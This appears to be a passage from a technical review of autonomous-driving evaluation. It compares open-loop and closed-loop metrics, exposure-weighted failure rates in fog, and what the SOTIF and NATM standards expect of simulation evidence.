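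Cars rarely change speed or direction abruptly, so a planner can often predict a car's position closely from its current motion. If a car travels straight and its acceleration differs from the prediction by a, the planned position after t seconds is wrong by at²/2. With an unexpected acceleration of 0.1 metres per second squared, the error is 5 centimetres after one second and 45 centimetres after three. Jia and colleagues note that about 75% of nuScenes frames only require the car to keep going straight. If the average error is 0.1 metres on those frames and 0.86 metres on the rest, the overall average is still 0.29 metres.

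The collision rate is low for a similar reason. The recorded driver didn't hit anyone, so a planned path close to the recorded one rarely leads to a collision. AD-MLP's rate is lower than VAD's, though three times that of VR-Drive with the original cameras. A planner with no camera input can therefore beat some camera policies on both of the usual open-loop measures.

This weakens open-loop fog results in particular. A policy that also receives the car's recent motion may score well in fog because the recording contains few moments when continuing that motion would be wrong, and those are the moments a fog test is meant to examine. This may be why Alpamayo R1's error rises only slightly in fog.

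AD-MLP failed almost completely in closed loop, successfully completing none of its routes on Bench2Drive and 1% in DriveE2E. Its open-loop error was also high, at 3.64 metres on Bench2Drive and 8.36 metres in DriveE2E. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that open-loop tests still have value when the scenes are varied enough.

The size of AD-MLP's error in DriveE2E suggests another cause, which is that the network had probably failed to learn even to continue at its current speed. Its plans were wrong by an average of 4.98 metres after one second. A plan that kept the current speed could miss by that much only if the car accelerated or braked at about 10 metres per second squared, which is harder than most emergency stops. Varied manoeuvres can't explain such an average. Extrapolating the car's last speed would be a better baseline for judging whether these scenes require vision.

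Open-loop scores do have uses. Jia and colleagues recommend displacement error as a check on training, because a very high value means something is broken. Collision rate may be more informative. When Yu and colleagues tested the planner UniAD at several stages of training, its open-loop collision rate tracked closed-loop success, but its displacement error did not.

### Open-loop and closed-loop rankings

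*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for policies tested both open-loop and closed-loop. For seven policies on Bench2Drive, it reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and driving score. A correlation of −1 would mean that lower error always went with better driving. Recalculating the rank correlation from the seven values in the paper's table gives about −0.14. With so few policies, neither figure differs reliably from zero.

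Displacement error is an unreliable guide to driving performance, as UniAD and VAD show. On Bench2Drive, UniAD had a lower displacement error than VAD but a slightly lower driving score. In DriveE2E, VAD had the lower error, 0.89 metres against 1.08, but succeeded on only 35% of routes, compared with 47% for UniAD.

NAVSIM's score does much better. It checks a four-second plan against the recorded traffic:

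PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP)/12

NC is the score for avoiding collisions that are the policy's fault, DAC for staying within the drivable area, TTC for keeping enough time before a possible collision, C for comfort, and EP for progress along the route. Across eight policies, the combined score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the Bench2Drive driving score. The correlation was 0.83 for progress alone and only 0.45 for collision avoidance alone, partly because all eight policies scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collision avoidance.

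The planner SafeDrive has the largest difference in rank, placing third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. It also has the best collision score of the eight. Wang and colleagues blame excessive caution, which they say earns penalties for driving too slowly. Their data fit this explanation poorly. SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than two of the policies that beat it in closed loop, and the scoring rules for these results count slow driving separately from the driving score. Chance could explain part of the difference, since the same policy's driving score varies by about five points between runs.

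Even a perfect correlation would only show that one score predicts another. Under the original CARLA rules, each penalty for driving too slowly multiplies the driving score by 0.7, and each collision with a vehicle multiplies it by 0.6. A policy that finishes a foggy route with two slowness penalties scores 49, while one that finishes after hitting a car scores 60. The score can therefore wrongly rank a policy that hits a car above one that drives slowly in fog.

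*Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) finds a large gap between open-loop and closed-loop results even in photorealistic simulators, notably for planners that generate a path by gradually refining random noise. Wang and colleagues cite a more encouraging result from Waymo, in which open-loop loss predicted closed-loop failures within a single family of networks, but not across families.

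### Averages and exposure

An average can hide a severe failure, as it did for hard rain in *CIRL*. The system that Hashimoto and colleagues built has an average error of 1.64 metres over six camera positions. The error is below one metre at five of them, but it is 6.61 metres when the cameras are mounted a metre further forward. A company that mounts its cameras there would get the larger error on every trip.

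Success rates also vary by manoeuvre. In DriveE2E, a version of TCP that follows its own planned path succeeded on 25.5% of routes overall, but on 89% of those that involved stopping at a red light and 9% of left turns.

An equally weighted average also treats every condition as equally common. Weighting each condition's failure rate by its exposure, the share of driving that takes place in that condition, gives the failure rate a fleet would experience. The numbers below are invented, but they show how much the choice of weights can change the result.

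| Condition | Share of trips | Policy A, failures per 1,000 trips | Policy B, failures per 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 70% | 1 | 3 |
| Clear night | 20% | 2 | 4 |
| Rain | 9% | 4 | 6 |
| Dense fog | 1% | 200 | 20 |
| Equal average | | 51.8 | 8.3 |
| Weighted by exposure | | 3.5 | 3.6 |

Policy B appears six times as safe as policy A under equal weights, but the two are nearly level when weighted by exposure. Policy A fails on one foggy trip in five, and these trips account for more than half of its failures despite being only 1% of its driving. In a region where fog makes up 5% of trips and clear days are correspondingly fewer, the weighted rates rise to 11.4 failures per 1,000 trips for A and 4.3 for B. If both cars reliably avoided driving in dense fog, A would be the better policy, with 1.5 failures per 1,000 trips compared with 3.5 for B.

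The right weighting depends on the purpose. An insurer might want the weighted rate. A passenger about to set off in fog needs the rate for fog, and so does a company deciding whether to include fog in the operational design domain.

Published benchmarks usually don't allow either calculation. Reweighting Bench2Drive's scores, for example, wouldn't isolate the effect of fog, because its test routes change town along with weather. A tester needs separate results for each fog level and an estimate of how often the fleet encounters that level at each speed, because fog poses a different risk on a motorway than in a car park.

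Coverage also depends on conditions between and beyond the tested levels. A sweep at 200, 100 and 50 metres of visibility does not include a drifting fog bank that cuts visibility from 400 metres to 40 within two seconds, even though the average visibility of that drive might fall well within the tested range.

### Why a failure says more than a pass

Calling a policy "safe in fog" is a claim about every foggy road the car will meet. One genuine failure refutes that claim for the condition in which it happened, while a pass supports it only for one route. Even if a policy drove all 220 Bench2Drive routes in fog without failing, its true failure rate could still be about 1.4% per route. Since the routes are around 150 metres long, that is one failure every 11 kilometres. Ordinary roads are less eventful than these routes, but the safety target is also far stricter. Lambertenghi and colleagues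 note that demonstrating a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers would take hundreds of millions of kilometres.

The simulator's known errors also make a failure stronger evidence about real roads than a pass. Fog in CARLA doesn't reduce tyre grip, affect the lidar or impair other drivers' vision. A policy that still hits a stopped car is unlikely to do better when all three get worse, but a policy that avoids the car in CARLA may not do so on a real road.

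A failure can still be an artefact, and repeating it doesn't settle the matter. Repetition with new random seeds rules out bad luck, but a flaw in the rendering will be there every time, as the Munich network's three failures suggest. Several checks help:

- Run the same route in clear air. If the policy fails there too, the fog isn't the cause.
- Render the scene in another way, for example by adding fog of the same visibility to recorded images. A failure that appears in only one renderer is suspect.
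- Look for a mechanism. When changing one input repairs the driving, as correcting for the encoded camera position did for the forward-shifted cameras, the tester has learned something about the policy itself.
- Repeat the worst cases on a test track.

Agreement between two simulators is reassuring but isn't proof, because both may share the same mistake. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore call for sets of paired tests that report every combination of results. An invented example for 1,000 foggy situations shows what these would add:

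| | Fails on the road | Passes on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 30 | 95 |
| Passes in simulation | 20 | 855 |

Only 24% of the 125 simulated failures would also happen on the road. That is still ten times the rate of real failures among the simulated passes, and 125 cases are few enough to investigate. The 20 real failures that the simulation missed are harder to deal with. They make up 40% of everything that would go wrong on the road, and nothing in the simulation distinguishes them from the other 855 passes. Running more simulations of the same kind narrows the statistical uncertainty but won't reveal them.

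### What standards ask of simulation evidence

ISO 21448, known as SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), covers hazards that arise even though nothing is broken, such as when a camera works as designed but can't see through fog. Under the standard, the manufacturer is expected to identify the conditions that trigger such hazards and to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, including the risk from situations nobody thought of. A fog sweep can help identify triggering conditions, but it does little to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, because it contains only the conditions its designer chose.

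The United Nations guidelines for automated vehicles, the New Assessment/Test Method (NATM), treat simulation as one source of evidence alongside track tests, road tests, audits and monitoring of vehicles in use. A manufacturer that relies on simulation is expected to show that its virtual tools are credible for the specific purpose, including by comparing their results with physical tests. For example, evidence that a simulator reproduces lane keeping on a dry road would not justify using it to test emergency braking in fog.

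Neither document gives a number for how closely simulated fog must match real fog. Lambertenghi and colleagues say researchers still have to turn the general aims into measurable criteria for specific claims. They suggest asking how accurate a simulator has to be for virtual and physical tests to lead to the same decision, such as which of two software versions to release. A correct ranking may be enough to choose between versions, but approving a car for fog at 90 km/h requires a reliable estimate of its failure rate.

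Regulators can also ask for evidence after a system is on the road. NHTSA, for example, has asked how far Tesla's system can detect objects in fog. An answer based on simulation would need road or track measurements to back it up.
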